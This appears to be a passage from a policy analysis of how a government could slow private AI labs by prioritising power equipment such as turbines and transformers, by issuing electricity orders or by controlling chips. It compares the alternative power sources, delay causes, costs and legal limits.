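The public would notice a shortage of transformers sooner than a shortage of turbines. A late turbine usually postpones a new plant, while a failed transformer can immediately cut power to a town or hospital if the utility has no spare. An exemption for emergency transformer replacements would be easier to police than one for turbines, since officials could inspect the failed transformer.

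## What could private data centers use instead?

A private lab that lost its place in the queue for heavy-duty turbines could power its campus with smaller turbines, gas engines or fuel cells. It would usually wait one to two years for them, and the extra cost would be small compared with the price of the chips. These machines could probably replace what data centers would lose if a public AI project took 5 GW of turbines a year, but it would be hard for them to replace every heavy-duty turbine that data centers now rely on, including those that utilities buy on their behalf.

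Many developers have already switched to truck-mounted generators, aeroderivative turbines, engines and used turbines from industrial plants, according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, which traced equipment deals and permits for on-site power at data centers. About 75 percent of the generating equipment it could identify, or 23 GW, ran on natural gas. Most of the press releases it found also mentioned renewables, but almost none of the developers planned to build any soon.

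### The alternatives to a heavy-duty turbine

Manufacturers rarely publish output or prices for individual products, so the figures marked "est." are rough estimates. Costs are for an installed plant unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Source of power | Output per year | Wait | Cost per kilowatt | Efficiency | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbines | 3–5 GW (est.) | 12–18 months in late 2025 | $1,500–2,000 (est.) | 36–40% | Google, Armstrong County, Texas: 930 MW |
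| Small and mid-sized industrial turbines | 5–6 GW (est.) | 1–3 years (est.) | $1,500–2,000 (est.) | 33–40% | xAI, Memphis: 247 MW |
| Gas engines | 5–10 GW (est.) | 1–2 years | $1,500–2,000 (est.) | 40–48% | Monarch Compute Campus: 2 GW, including batteries |
| Fuel cells | Almost 5 GW | 2 months to over a year (est.) | $2,900, equipment only (est.) | 50–60% when new | Google, Wyoming: 900 MW |
| Converted aircraft engines | 1 GW (est.) | 1–2 years (est.) | $1,000, turbine only (est.) | 37–40% | Two data-center projects: 1 GW |
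| Refurbished turbines | Under 1 GW (est.) | Under a year (est.) | Varies | 30–37% | — |
| Heavy-duty turbines from Ansaldo and Doosan | 3–5 GW (est.) | 1–3 years (est.) | — | 37–42% | Pacifico Energy, Texas: 624 MW |
| Solar with batteries | Not limited by turbine factories | 1–2 years (est.) | $7,600 per kilowatt of steady supply (est.) | — | GW Ranch, Texas: 750 MW of solar planned |

#### Smaller turbines

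GE Vernova is supplying 29 aeroderivative turbines, almost 1 GW, to OpenAI's Stargate project. S&P Global reported in October 2025 that lead times for new aeroderivatives had risen to 12 to 18 months. Lead times have probably lengthened since, because GE Vernova signed contracts for 61 aeroderivatives in a single quarter of 2026. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Google was long the most reluctant of the big technology companies to burn gas on site, but it is now installing 930 MW of aeroderivatives at an off-grid campus in Texas.

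These turbines burn more fuel per megawatt-hour than a combined-cycle plant. With gas at an illustrative $4 per million British thermal units, a 60 percent efficient plant spends about $23 on gas per megawatt-hour, while a 37 percent efficient turbine spends about $37. For a steady 1 GW, the difference is about $125 million a year.

Industrial turbines are another option. Power Magazine reports that Siemens Energy is raising its annual production capacity for mid-sized turbines from about 50 in its 2025 financial year to 80 in 2026 and 100 in 2028. At an average of 50 MW each, 80 turbines would total 4 GW. Baker Hughes and Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines make smaller ones. In 2025, the health department in Memphis, Tennessee, gave xAI an air permit for 15 turbines totaling 247 MW.

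Two smaller makers of heavy-duty turbines have also entered the American market. Ansaldo will start delivering eight turbines to the developer Pacifico Energy in 2027. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility won its first export orders in late 2025, when American customers ordered five 380 MW turbines. Doosan's standard design suits the American grid, which runs at 60 hertz like South Korea's. If Doosan built eight of these turbines a year, it would add about 3 GW a year to the world's supply.

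Used jet engines are a smaller source. ProEnergy, a Missouri company, rebuilds engines from wide-body airliners as 48 MW generators, and by late 2025 it had sold 21 for two data-center projects. The aircraft company Boom Supersonic is adapting its own engine design to generate power. In December 2025, it announced an order worth about $1.25 billion for 29 turbines from Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus. Boom is new to the power business, so its delivery dates are less certain than an established maker's.

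Refurbished turbines can arrive quickly because they already exist, but the supply depends on how many plants close. Many are also old, inefficient or built for the wrong grid frequency.

#### Gas engines

A gas engine uses pistons, like a car engine, to drive a generator. Engines come in small units, so a developer can start with a few and add more as buildings open. According to Power Magazine, the largest modern gas generator packages produce about 2.5 MW, and the wait for a large one can be up to a year or more. TechRepublic's *Power Is the New Gold Rush for AI Data Centers* puts the wait at a year or two. Wärtsilä, a Finnish maker of ship engines, sells much larger gas engines and has an order for 282 MW at a data center in Ohio.

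Caterpillar has agreed to supply 2 GW of engines and batteries to the planned Monarch Compute Campus from 2027, according to HeadTopics' *Caterpillar profitiert vom KI-Boom*. Anthropic and Meta have each signed a deal with Enchanted Rock for 300 to 500 MW. Enchanted Rock's generators produce 0.5 MW apiece, so each deal covers 600 to 1,000 of them.

TechRepublic also describes data centers that run on generators for their first couple of years, then keep them as backup once the grid or a permanent plant can supply the site. Data centers need backup power anyway, so using engines for those first years adds less to the total cost than their purchase price suggests.

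#### Fuel cells

A fuel cell makes electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Bloom Energy, the main supplier of fuel cells to data centers, had planned to reach 2 GW of annual production capacity by the end of 2026, according to Utility Dive's *Increasing capacity to meet demand*. International Business Times Australia's *Bloom Energy Stock Slides 11% Even After Revenue Soars 138%* reported that the company was approaching 5 GW by October 2026.

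Bloom can install them quickly too. Its chief executive, KR Sridhar, said the company powered an Oracle site in Utah less than two months after announcing the project, according to 董, in *晚一季度交电，客户损失上百亿美元！*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. New customers may wait longer, because Bloom has large commitments:

- SpaceX has applied for a permit to install about 4.3 GW in Texas, but has no confirmed contract, according to International Business Times Australia's *Bloom Energy Stock Extends Explosive Rally*.
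- Oracle's agreement covers up to 2.8 GW, of which it has contracted 1.2 GW.
- The developer Aligned is building a 2 GW campus in Pennsylvania that will use Bloom's cells, according to Asianet Newsable's *Bloom Energy Gains Another ‘Meaningful’ Proof Point*.
- The utility American Electric Power has an agreement for up to 1 GW.
- NTT DATA has ordered 900 MW for data centers in several countries, with the first shipments in 2027.

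If all these went ahead and Bloom's cells supplied the whole Pennsylvania campus, they would total about 11 GW, more than two years of output at 5 GW a year.

The performance of Bloom's fuel cells is disputed. Hunterbrook's *Do Bloom’s Fuel Cells Work as Claimed?* argues that data centers would probably have to use more gas, install more cells and replace them more often than buyers usually assume. Hunterbrook has an affiliated investment fund that can profit when a company's shares fall, and Bloom has rejected claims that an earlier Hunterbrook article made about its finances. If the cells did wear out early, a lab would depend on the factory again within a few years, and the state could then put other buyers ahead of it.

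Sridhar also said the systems don't need an air-pollution permit, but SpaceX applied for an air-quality permit for its Texas site, so fuel cells may save less time on permitting than he suggests.

#### Solar with batteries

Solar panels need neither gas turbines nor pipelines, but data centers also need power at night. To supply a steady 1 GW, or 24 gigawatt-hours a day, a developer would need about 4 GW of panels averaging six hours of full output a day, and batteries storing about 16 gigawatt-hours. At illustrative prices of $1,100 per kilowatt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, that would cost $7.6 billion, about three times as much as a combined-cycle plant.

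Even then, the site would run short during several cloudy days in a row or when snow covered the panels. S&P Global (2026) found gas cheaper, but noted that a combined-cycle plant is typically out of service about 9 percent of the year, mostly for planned maintenance, so a campus that relied on one plant would also need backup.

For most labs, solar would save fuel but not replace gas-fired generators. At GW Ranch in Texas, for example, Pacifico has a permit for up to 7.65 GW of gas turbine generation and also plans up to 750 MW of solar and 1.8 GW of batteries.

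### How much could the alternatives supply?

Without solar, the alternatives in the table total 22 to 33 GW a year. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at about 30 GW in late 2025.

American data centers could not buy all of this, because oil fields, factories and foreign utilities want the same machines. An off-grid campus also needs spares. If American data centers got half the output and kept a fifth of that as spares, they would gain 9 to 13 GW of usable power a year. Wood Mackenzie's forecast implies that they will grow by about 21.5 GW a year to 2030, so these sources could cover roughly 40 to 60 percent of the growth.

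But customers have already ordered much of this equipment, so a displaced lab would depend on how much more it could get by paying extra or waiting for factories to expand. If the public project claimed 5 GW of GE Vernova's turbines a year, data centers would lose only 1 to 2 GW. Bloom's capacity alone has grown by almost 3 GW a year beyond its earlier target.

A complete ban would be much harder to work around. At GE Vernova's planned output of 30 GW in 2030, data centers would lose 6 GW a year if the ban covered only direct purchases, or 12 GW if it also covered purchases by utilities on their behalf. The loss would be larger if the ban extended to Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi.

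Labs would also have time to prepare, because a campus that lost a heavy-duty turbine wouldn't go short of electricity until about 18 months after the turbine's original shipping date. A lab that ordered engines as soon as it learned of the delay could have many of them by then. It would still need gas and local permits, and might not get either. SemiAnalysis reports that xAI built a gigawatt-scale power plant in Mississippi when neighboring Tennessee couldn't deliver in time.

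### Which of them share the same shortage?

All the turbines need heat-resistant blades and vanes. Aeroderivatives compete most directly with jet engines for these parts, and the U.S. Navy uses one aeroderivative, the LM2500, in its destroyers. A lab that buys from Ansaldo or Doosan gets a turbine from another assembly line, but the blades may come from the same foundries. Converted and refurbished turbines reuse many large parts, though they often need new blades.

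A government could slow production of heavy-duty, industrial and aeroderivative turbines at once by controlling sales of castings at a few foundries, without tracking each finished machine. These controls would also delay airliners and spare parts for power plants. The casting bottleneck may be easing. Siemens Energy's Bruch said in August that the company had made substantial progress on castings and forgings, though he expected problems for several more quarters.

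Gas engines and fuel cells don't need turbine blades. Engines use iron castings, crankshafts and turbochargers. The ceramic in fuel cells like Bloom's usually contains yttrium or scandium, both subject to Chinese export licensing.

But the makers of these alternatives also have backlogs. Caterpillar's almost doubled in a year to $78 billion, according to *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand* (Owens, 2026), although that includes construction and mining machines. Baker Hughes had a record $37.1 billion backlog in its energy and industrial equipment division after orders for gas equipment rose more than fivefold, according to *Siemens Energy Posts Record Backlog* (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). Some of that growth came from plants that liquefy natural gas for export, which compete with data centers for small turbines.

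### How could a lab avoid waiting for a large transformer?

A lab has more ways to redesign a campus around a missing transformer than around a missing turbine.

| Option | Likely wait | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refurbished unit | Months, if a suitable one exists | It must match the site's voltages |
| Several smaller units | About a year or more | More material, land and switchgear |
| On-site generation at medium voltage | Depends on the generators | Little or no grid connection |
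| Import through a broker | 12–14 months after design approval | Tariffs and utilities' vendor rules |
| Solid-state transformer | Uncertain | Unproven at high voltage |
| Equipment already in stock | None | Quantities are unknown |

Using several smaller transformers costs more because large ones need less material per MVA. As a rule of thumb, a transformer's weight grows with its rating to the power of 3/4, so splitting one unit into n equal ones multiplies the total weight by n^(1/4). Four 75 MVA units would together weigh about 41 percent more than one 300 MVA unit. Smaller units help most at 138 kV, because at 345 kV even a small transformer needs heavy insulation and a high-voltage test bay.

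More units also require more switchgear, so a lab that avoids the transformer shortage this way could still have to wait for circuit breakers. Switchgear had an average lead time of 44 weeks in the spring of 2025. Power Magazine reports that medium-voltage switchgear costs 50 percent more than in 2021.

An off-grid campus can avoid the largest transformers. A 34 MW generator at 13.8 kV supplies about 1,400 amperes per phase, which ordinary medium-voltage equipment can carry to a nearby building. Combining 1 GW at that voltage would produce a current of about 42,000 amperes, more than ten times what a standard switchboard can handle. The designer would therefore divide the campus into about 30 blocks, each with its own generator. Sharing spare power between blocks would be harder, so the campus would need more generators.

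Imports already supply most American demand for transformers. The broker Patrick Tarver, who disputes that there is a shortage, adds 12 to 15 percent to the factory price and says his transformers are still much cheaper than those of the largest makers. His prices may rise if many more buyers turn to him. American tariffs of up to 50 percent on copper add to costs, and rules on foreign content discourage projects that rely on federal incentives from using Chinese-linked transformers.

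Solid-state transformers use electronic switches to raise the frequency of the current before it reaches the core. The voltage in each turn of a coil is proportional to the frequency and to the core's area, so a higher frequency allows a much smaller core. Startups such as Heron Power and DG Matrix are developing solid-state transformers for data centers. These devices can replace some of the equipment between the medium-voltage supply and the server racks, but they are unlikely to replace a 345 kV substation transformer this decade.

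Some cloud companies have probably bought spare transformers and ordered ahead for sites they have not chosen, but they don't publish their stocks. The state would find it hard to take this equipment with a rated order, because a cloud company does not normally sell transformers. The Defense Production Act does prohibit hoarding materials that the President designates as scarce, but a company could reply that it needs the transformers for planned campuses.

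### How much more could a lab afford to pay?

Epoch AI's estimate for the eight buildings at Abilene implies that a campus of about 1 GW costs $31 billion, including chips. An industry newsletter from avanzaenergy, *How AI Data Centers Are Driving a $42 Billion Onsite Generation Boom*, puts combined-cycle plants at $2,200 to $2,500 per kilowatt. A 1 GW plant would therefore cost $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, or 7 to 8 percent as much as the campus. If the price of the plant doubled, the lab would pay at most $2.5 billion more.

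Whether that is worth paying depends on the cost of delay. 董 reports that Sridhar, quoting Nvidia's chief executive, said a 1 GW data center loses $10 billion in revenue for each quarter of delay. That figure is revenue rather than profit, and both men sell equipment to data centers, so they have a reason to make delay sound expensive.

A more cautious method is to spread the $31 billion over five years, roughly the useful life of the chips. An idle campus would then lose about $1.55 billion of its value each quarter. If a public project's claim of 5 GW a year delayed a lab's turbine by ten months, as it would for a customer originally due at the end of 2030, the lab would lose about $5.2 billion by this method, or $33 billion by Nvidia's. Even the lower figure would justify paying an extra $5,200 per kilowatt to avoid the delay, about twice the full price of a combined-cycle plant.

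The lower figure is for a lab that has already bought its chips. A lab that expected the delay could postpone the purchase and lose less, though it would still fall behind its competitors.

On-site power also costs more to run. AIGazine cites an estimate by the bank BNP Paribas of about $175 per megawatt-hour for on-site gas power, roughly double the typical industrial rate. For a steady 1 GW, the extra cost would be about $770 million a year. By the cautious method, the campus would lose the same amount by sitting idle for six and a half weeks.

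A rich lab would therefore pay almost any likely premium to avoid a long delay. A smaller lab might be unable to raise the deposits, so high prices would favor companies already ahead. They would also draw machines away from oil fields, factories and utilities, which earn much less from each megawatt.

### Could the state put ratings on the alternatives too?

The state could extend the program to each alternative, but the number of machines and companies it had to cover would grow quickly. The supplier counts below are rough estimates.

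| Added to the program | Machines for 1 GW, without spares | Suppliers | Other buyers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbines | 2–13 | About five outside China | Utilities |
| Aeroderivative and industrial turbines | 16–60 | About ten, plus rebuilders | Navies, oil and gas companies |
| Gas engines | 400–2,000 at 0.5–2.5 MW each | Dozens of makers and assemblers | Hospitals, waterworks, oil fields |
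| Fuel cells | About 3,000 | One main supplier | Factories, shops, utilities |
| Solar panels and batteries | Millions | Hundreds | Households, utilities |

Supervising the buyers would be even harder. GE Vernova's gas-turbine contracts involve about 100 customers, whereas Utility Dive reports that Bloom's equipment was already in more than 1,000 locations when the company had deployed only 1.4 GW. A lab could also buy engines through a rental company or an oilfield contractor, whose orders would not mention a data center.

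As with turbines, officials could keep engines from labs only by rating many other buyers' orders or by allocating the engines directly. If they rated orders for both hospital generators and oilfield engines, for example, they would have to decide which order should get a scarce turbocharger first.

The legal case would also weaken as the program spread to substitutes. An allocation order requires officials to show that the equipment is scarce, which would be easy for a turbine with a five-year queue but harder for a fuel cell that its maker can deliver in a few months. If rated orders filled Bloom's factories, fuel cells would become scarce too, but a court might ask whether the government had created the shortage.

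American ratings would not apply to several important suppliers. Ansaldo builds turbines in Italy, Doosan builds them in South Korea, and Wärtsilä makes engines in Europe. Labs could turn to these companies as soon as American factories became less reliable, and the companies would have good reason to expand.

Bloom would be the easiest target. It makes its fuel cells in California and Delaware, so the government could control almost 5 GW of annual output through one company. Caterpillar also builds many of its engines and turbines in the United States. By rating orders at GE Vernova, Bloom and Caterpillar, the government could restrict much of the American supply without supervising hundreds of manufacturers, but it would still have to distinguish data-center orders from other orders.

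## Is equipment a stronger lever than electricity or chips?

Equipment priority is probably the weakest of the three levers for a government that wants to hold back private labs. An electricity order can affect a running data center within days, and control of AI chips could slow new campuses within months. Diverting heavy-duty turbines would not leave labs short of electricity until mid-2028. It would also delay only campuses that nothing else was holding up, and in 2026 many data centers were late for other reasons.

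### What delays AI data centers?

There appears to be no public count of how many gigawatts each cause has delayed. One of the two most detailed studies, by the research firm Sightline Climate (2026), tracks 777 data centers of more than 50 MW announced worldwide since 2024. According to Latitude Media (2026), Sightline analyst Olivia Wang attributed delays to power constraints, shortages of equipment and labor, and local opposition, and found the longest delays among smaller and newer companies.

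For SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, checked individual sites against local filings and satellite images. They put most delays down to unrealistic announcements, inexperienced builders, permits and local opposition. Equipment played a part in the three cases they describe at length, but it was not the main cause in any of them:

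- In New Jersey, a developer working for the cloud company Nebius planned to finish a 50 MW building in four months and took ten or eleven. Late suppliers accounted for two months of that. Most of the rest went on installing cooling and other equipment.
- In Denton, Texas, Core Scientific blamed permits, weather and a redesign for new Nvidia chips. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer added to the delay.
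- In New Mexico, Oracle planned to power a campus with gas turbines, and the application for one of its two plants listed two models "depending on availability for purchase". The turbines could not get air permits in time, so Oracle switched to fuel cells in April 2026. But fuel cells also need gas, and in March the state had refused to let the campus's pipeline cross its land. SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029.

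A government that had taken Oracle's turbines would not have delayed the New Mexico campus by a day.

Other evidence comes from market surveys and companies with a commercial interest. Construction Owners' *Data center boom hits late-2025 slowdown* (2026) reports figures from the property firm CBRE. ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) is a forecast by a consultancy. ProLift, which moves heavy equipment, cites economists at Allianz Research in *Tech companies need more data centers*. Siemens Energy gave its view of the turbine market in S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). Mint's *Power equipment makers struggle to keep pace with India’s data centre boom* draws on manufacturers' earnings calls.

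| Source | Sample and method | Main limits named |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | 777 large projects worldwide, from announcements and construction milestones | Power, equipment, labor, local opposition |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | North American sites, from filings and satellite images | Permits, pipelines, optimistic schedules |
| CBRE, in Construction Owners | Major North American markets, late 2025 | Power |
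| ABI Research | Forecast for the United States, November 2026 | Local bans, permits |
| Allianz Research, in ProLift | Economists' assessment | Permits, electrical equipment, a shortage of 439,000 workers |
| Siemens Energy, in S&P Global | Maker's statement to investors | Turbine supply |
| Six manufacturers, in Mint | Earnings calls in India | Transformers, switchgear, backup generators |

The sources disagree most about local opposition. ABI Research counts more than 500 American counties and municipalities that restricted or banned data centers in 2026. Five months earlier, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found that such bans mostly covered places where nobody was about to build. In Maine, for example, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban, developers had planned less than 5 MW. Both could be right, since SemiAnalysis was forecasting 2026 and ABI Research mostly considers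 projects that would start in 2027 or later.

Grid connections can take longer to get than turbines. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. A campus that depends on such a connection gains nothing from getting its transformer early.

Few of these sources cite chips or memory as a cause, though TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* lists a global chip shortage among the industry's problems. The methods may hide some of the effect, because a satellite image can show cooling units on the roof but not whether the building contains chips.

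### Where did the "half of 2026" claim come from?

Sightline Climate's outlook of February 24, 2026, predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the data-center capacity due worldwide that year would be delayed past the end of the year. It based this on three findings: only about 5 GW of the at least 16 GW due in 2026 was under construction, large data centers usually take 12 to 18 months to build, and 26 percent of the capacity due in 2025 had slipped. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) correctly reported the estimate as global, but many news outlets that spring turned it into a claim that about half of the capacity planned for the United States in 2026 faced delay or cancellation.

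Bloomberg published an American version on April 1, using Sightline Climate's data. According to Futurism (2026), it put the capacity due in the United States at 12 GW, with only a third under construction. Bloomberg's article was about the country's dependence on Chinese electrical parts, which made the delays look like an equipment problem. Semafor's *US data center buildout slows on supply hurdles* (2026) reported that a shortage of electrical equipment had hampered construction.

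Later reports misstated the figures. TechSpot (2026) applied the global range of 30 to 50 percent to the United States, and ProLift attributed the whole 16 GW to the United States. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed the same figures to a firm called Currence. Every number matched February's, so the article was not independent confirmation, though a reader could easily have taken it for that. The word "canceled" was also misleading, because Sightline Climate had counted only nine cancellations.

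Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reject the estimate. They say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction, and that projects with no site work or equipment orders were never going to open in 2026. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its own year-end forecast by only about 1 percent for sites that cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5 percent for sites they lease. The firm sells these forecasts, so it benefits from discrediting cheaper ones. But its objection to the method is sound, because half of all announced capacity can be late while nearly all the serious projects are on time.

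Even Sightline Climate's figures are consistent with a growing industry. The 16 GW due in 2026 was nearly three times what developers completed in 2025, so if half of it slipped, completions would still rise by a third or more.

### Does scarce equipment limit growth or only raise its cost?

Those who see equipment as the limit point out that a cheap part can delay an expensive data center. Techstrong.it puts transformers, switchgear and batteries at less than 10 percent of a data center's cost, yet calls them the deciding factor in whether a project opens on time. Some of the delay comes from smaller parts such as transformer bushings, for which Knuhtsen and colleagues report quoted waits of three to five years from the German company Reinhausen.

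RAND adds that leaving the grid does not solve the problem, because off-grid campuses need many of the same components. In its scenarios, disruptions to the supply of generating equipment reduce the capacity available in 2030 by 7 to 31 percent. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, also describes a severe near-term supply crunch, but it covers electricity as a whole. Hitachi Energy's Andreas Schierenbeck told Mint that a data center takes one to three years to build, while the power plants and lines that supply it can take about a decade.

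Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Large buyers' behavior supports this view. Siemens Energy told investors that customers, especially data-center developers, were paying extra for faster delivery. The biggest American technology companies can afford to pay extra, since they will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

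Private buyers also order equipment early. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the deal to supply Microsoft with their electricity. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that cloud companies now order transformers and switchgear well before construction starts, and that some quietly buy from Chinese makers. Buying from China may become harder, since RAND notes that the White House declared a national emergency in August 2026 over foreign-made equipment on the power grid.

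The two views are more compatible than they seem. Scarcity is mostly a cost for a single rich lab, because it can outbid other buyers. But total factory output is nearly fixed for a few years, so when one buyer gets a turbine sooner, another has to wait longer. Since the leading labs can pay the most, they would be among the last to run short even if a public AI project had priority.

### How do the three levers compare?

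| | Equipment priority | Electricity orders | Control of AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of effect | About 18 months or more for heavy-duty turbines | Days, in an emergency | Months |
| Reach over running sites | Spare parts only | Direct, if the site uses the grid | Upgrades and replacements only |
| Ability to single out AI labs | Poor | Fair, since large connections are easy to identify | Good |
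| Suppliers to supervise | Three main turbine makers, but dozens for transformers and substitutes | One grid operator and the utilities in each region | A few chip designers, one dominant manufacturer and three memory makers |
| Ease of evasion | Easy, through other generators or a utility | Harder, but possible with on-site power | Harder, but possible through smuggling or renting chips abroad |
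| Harm to others | High, mainly to utilities and their customers | Low to moderate, including pollution from backup generators | Moderate, mainly to other users of AI |
| Reversibility | Slow, because a lost slot may take years to replace | Hours or days | Months |

The ratings are judgments, and they assume that the government has the legal power to use each lever as it wants, which it often doesn't. The most important difference between the levers is whether they affect existing sites. Equipment priority slows additions to capacity years from now but leaves today's computers running, while an electricity order can affect them immediately.

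### What happened in PJM in June 2026?

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 mostly mid-Atlantic states and Washington, D.C. In late June 2026, it expected a heat wave to push demand close to a record. On June 27 it asked the Department of Energy for authority over backup generators, and the department granted it on June 30, effective at 11:59 p.m., according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

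The law behind the order lets the Energy Secretary direct the generation and delivery of electricity when a sudden rise in demand or a shortage creates an emergency. Under the order, PJM could make data centers and other large customers switch from the grid to their own generators and batteries, as a last resort before cutting off ordinary customers. PJM's request covered sites with peak demand of at least 50 MW, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave*. PJM could also ask local utilities to disconnect such sites where lawful.

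PJM almost used this power on the evening of July 2. It asked for an extension the next day, and the Department of Energy granted one that same day, until July 7 (*Order No. 202-26-33A*, 2026). The department had issued similar orders for PJM in January and May, and it issued another in mid-July. The American Public Power Association (2026) reported that backup generators in Florida did run under three emergency orders in February.

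So officials can reach hundreds of running sites within three days. But under the June order, a lab's data center with working generators could have kept computing, with higher fuel costs and more pollution for its neighbors. The order was meant to prevent blackouts, and the government would have to show a real shortage each time it issued one.

A longer disconnection would do much more harm. OpenAI's Abilene campus draws close to 1 GW and has a 360 MW gas plant, so without grid power or other generators it could run only about a third of its equipment.

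The June order also exempted backup generators that serve critical needs, including those at defense facilities. A public AI project on a military base could probably have claimed that exemption, while a private lab next door could not. The exemption was meant to protect hospitals, airports and the armed forces, but it shows how an electricity order could treat public and private AI projects differently without mentioning AI.

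#### Texas and the right to connect

Governments can also use electricity to slow new sites. In Texas, requests from large new customers grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 474 GW in June 2026, about 90 percent of it for data centers (McEntush 2026, *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait*). The state then froze new approvals. McEntush, who works for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs AI companies, attributes the freeze partly to the coming election and partly to the large number of speculative requests.

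Texas had also begun to attach conditions to its approvals. In May, regulators approved a 760 MW campus beside a gas plant on condition that it could cut its electricity use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from the grid operator. Two Crusoe data centers in Armstrong County must meet the same rule, so all three sites will be able to reduce their grid use when they open.

A federal public AI project would not hold all these powers. State regulators decide many questions about large customers, and a governor who wanted the jobs and tax revenue could refuse to help.

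### Why would chip controls be more precise?

Advanced AI chips have few uses outside AI, whereas a turbine can power a town. Officials can therefore target AI by controlling chip sales, without tracing electricity through a wholesale market. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the high-speed memory the chips use.

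Chip controls would also reach campuses that already have their power equipment. ABI Research says that American developers have 70 GW of data centers under construction and will finish most of them. Many of these developers have presumably secured their transformers and turbines, so a new priority rating would come too late to stop them. But manufacturers have yet to make most of the chips for buildings that open in 2028. Withholding chips would leave those buildings empty and stop labs from getting more computing power from old campuses by replacing their chips.

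The United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing power in 2025, and companies owned about 80 percent of the world total, according to Epoch AI figures in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. If the US government controlled domestic chip sales, it would therefore reach most of the market.

The American chip rules in force since 2022 restrict exports, chiefly to China, and do not stop Nvidia from selling to a lab in Texas. To hold chips back at home, the government would need a new law or an allocation order, which would require the same difficult findings as an order for turbines. Chips are also easier to smuggle than turbines. Smugglers have moved restricted chips across borders in ordinary freight, which nobody could do with a turbine that weighs hundreds of tons.

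Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) warns that policymakers pay too much attention to chips, cloud services and models, and too little to energy and other inputs. That is a fair criticism of a strategy for building AI over a decade, but chips remain the more precise tool for slowing particular companies over the next two years.

### What would a combination add?

Combining equipment priority with limits on grid supply would block the main way around each. A lab that loses its turbine can ask a utility for power, and a lab that can't get a grid connection can buy a turbine. Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, found that campuses with on-site or hybrid power made up less than 10 percent of announced projects but nearly half of announced capacity, so a grid limit alone would miss some of the largest campuses.

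The freeze in Texas may already be making equipment a stronger lever, because developers who cannot connect to the grid have to order more generators. A government could restrict new grid connections first, for an early effect, and ratings on turbines would start to reduce off-grid capacity from mid-2028. For campuses on the grid, nearly all of the effect would come from the connection limit.

Labs could respond by leaving. ABI Research expects large training sites to move to remote self-powered campuses, federal land, and countries such as Canada and the Gulf states. American officials could refuse to license chip exports to the foreign sites. But officials willing to use chip controls that widely would have little need to ration turbines, because a campus without chips doesn't need much electricity.

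### Could a threat bring labs into a public project?

A lab might join a public AI project to avoid a possible delay in getting equipment. Joining is worthwhile if p × L is greater than J, where p is the lab's estimate of the chance that it will otherwise lose its place in the queue, L is what it would lose from the delay, and J is what it would give up by joining.

For a 1 GW campus with its chips already bought, a ten-month delay would cost about $5.2 billion by the cautious method used earlier. If the lab thought there was a 20 percent chance of this delay, avoiding the risk would be worth about $1 billion to it. That might persuade a lab to sell the government computing time or lend it researchers. It is unlikely to persuade a leading lab to hand over its best models or its independence, which its owners probably value at far more than $1 billion.

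Three things also make the threat less believable. Manufacturers choose which unrated customers to delay, so no lab could be sure that it would be the one delayed. The effect on electricity supply would arrive only a few months before the November 2028 presidential election, so a lab might decide to wait for the next administration. If officials openly threatened labs that refused to join, they would give those labs evidence that the ratings were meant to punish competitors rather than meet a defense need.

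A public threat could also backfire. Labs would rush to reserve turbines and engines before the ratings began, which would lengthen the queue for utilities and smaller companies. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that suppliers of on-site power commonly ask for 10 to 15 percent up front to hold a place, which a rich lab could easily afford.

It would be easier to defend an offer that let labs become contractors and use the program's ratings, though facility equipment would require special authority. If one lab accepted and took 5 GW of turbines a year, a competitor expecting delivery at the end of 2030 would wait about ten months longer. Each lab would then have a reason to join before the others, even if all of them would have preferred that nobody did. This pressure would fade as more labs joined, because there would be fewer outsiders to displace and the members would compete with one another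 for the same turbines.

This kind of bargain has small precedents. In October 2025, the Energy Secretary asked federal regulators to consider giving faster grid connections to large customers that can quickly raise or lower their demand, according to Semafor's *US energy department takes new steps to power AI data centers* (2025), and industry groups welcomed the idea. Texas regulators offered approval in return for the ability to cut power within 30 minutes. But promising to use less electricity on a few hot evenings is a much smaller concession for a lab than joining a government project. The Texas regulators also had more leverage than a turbine program would, since they could refuse permission immediately.
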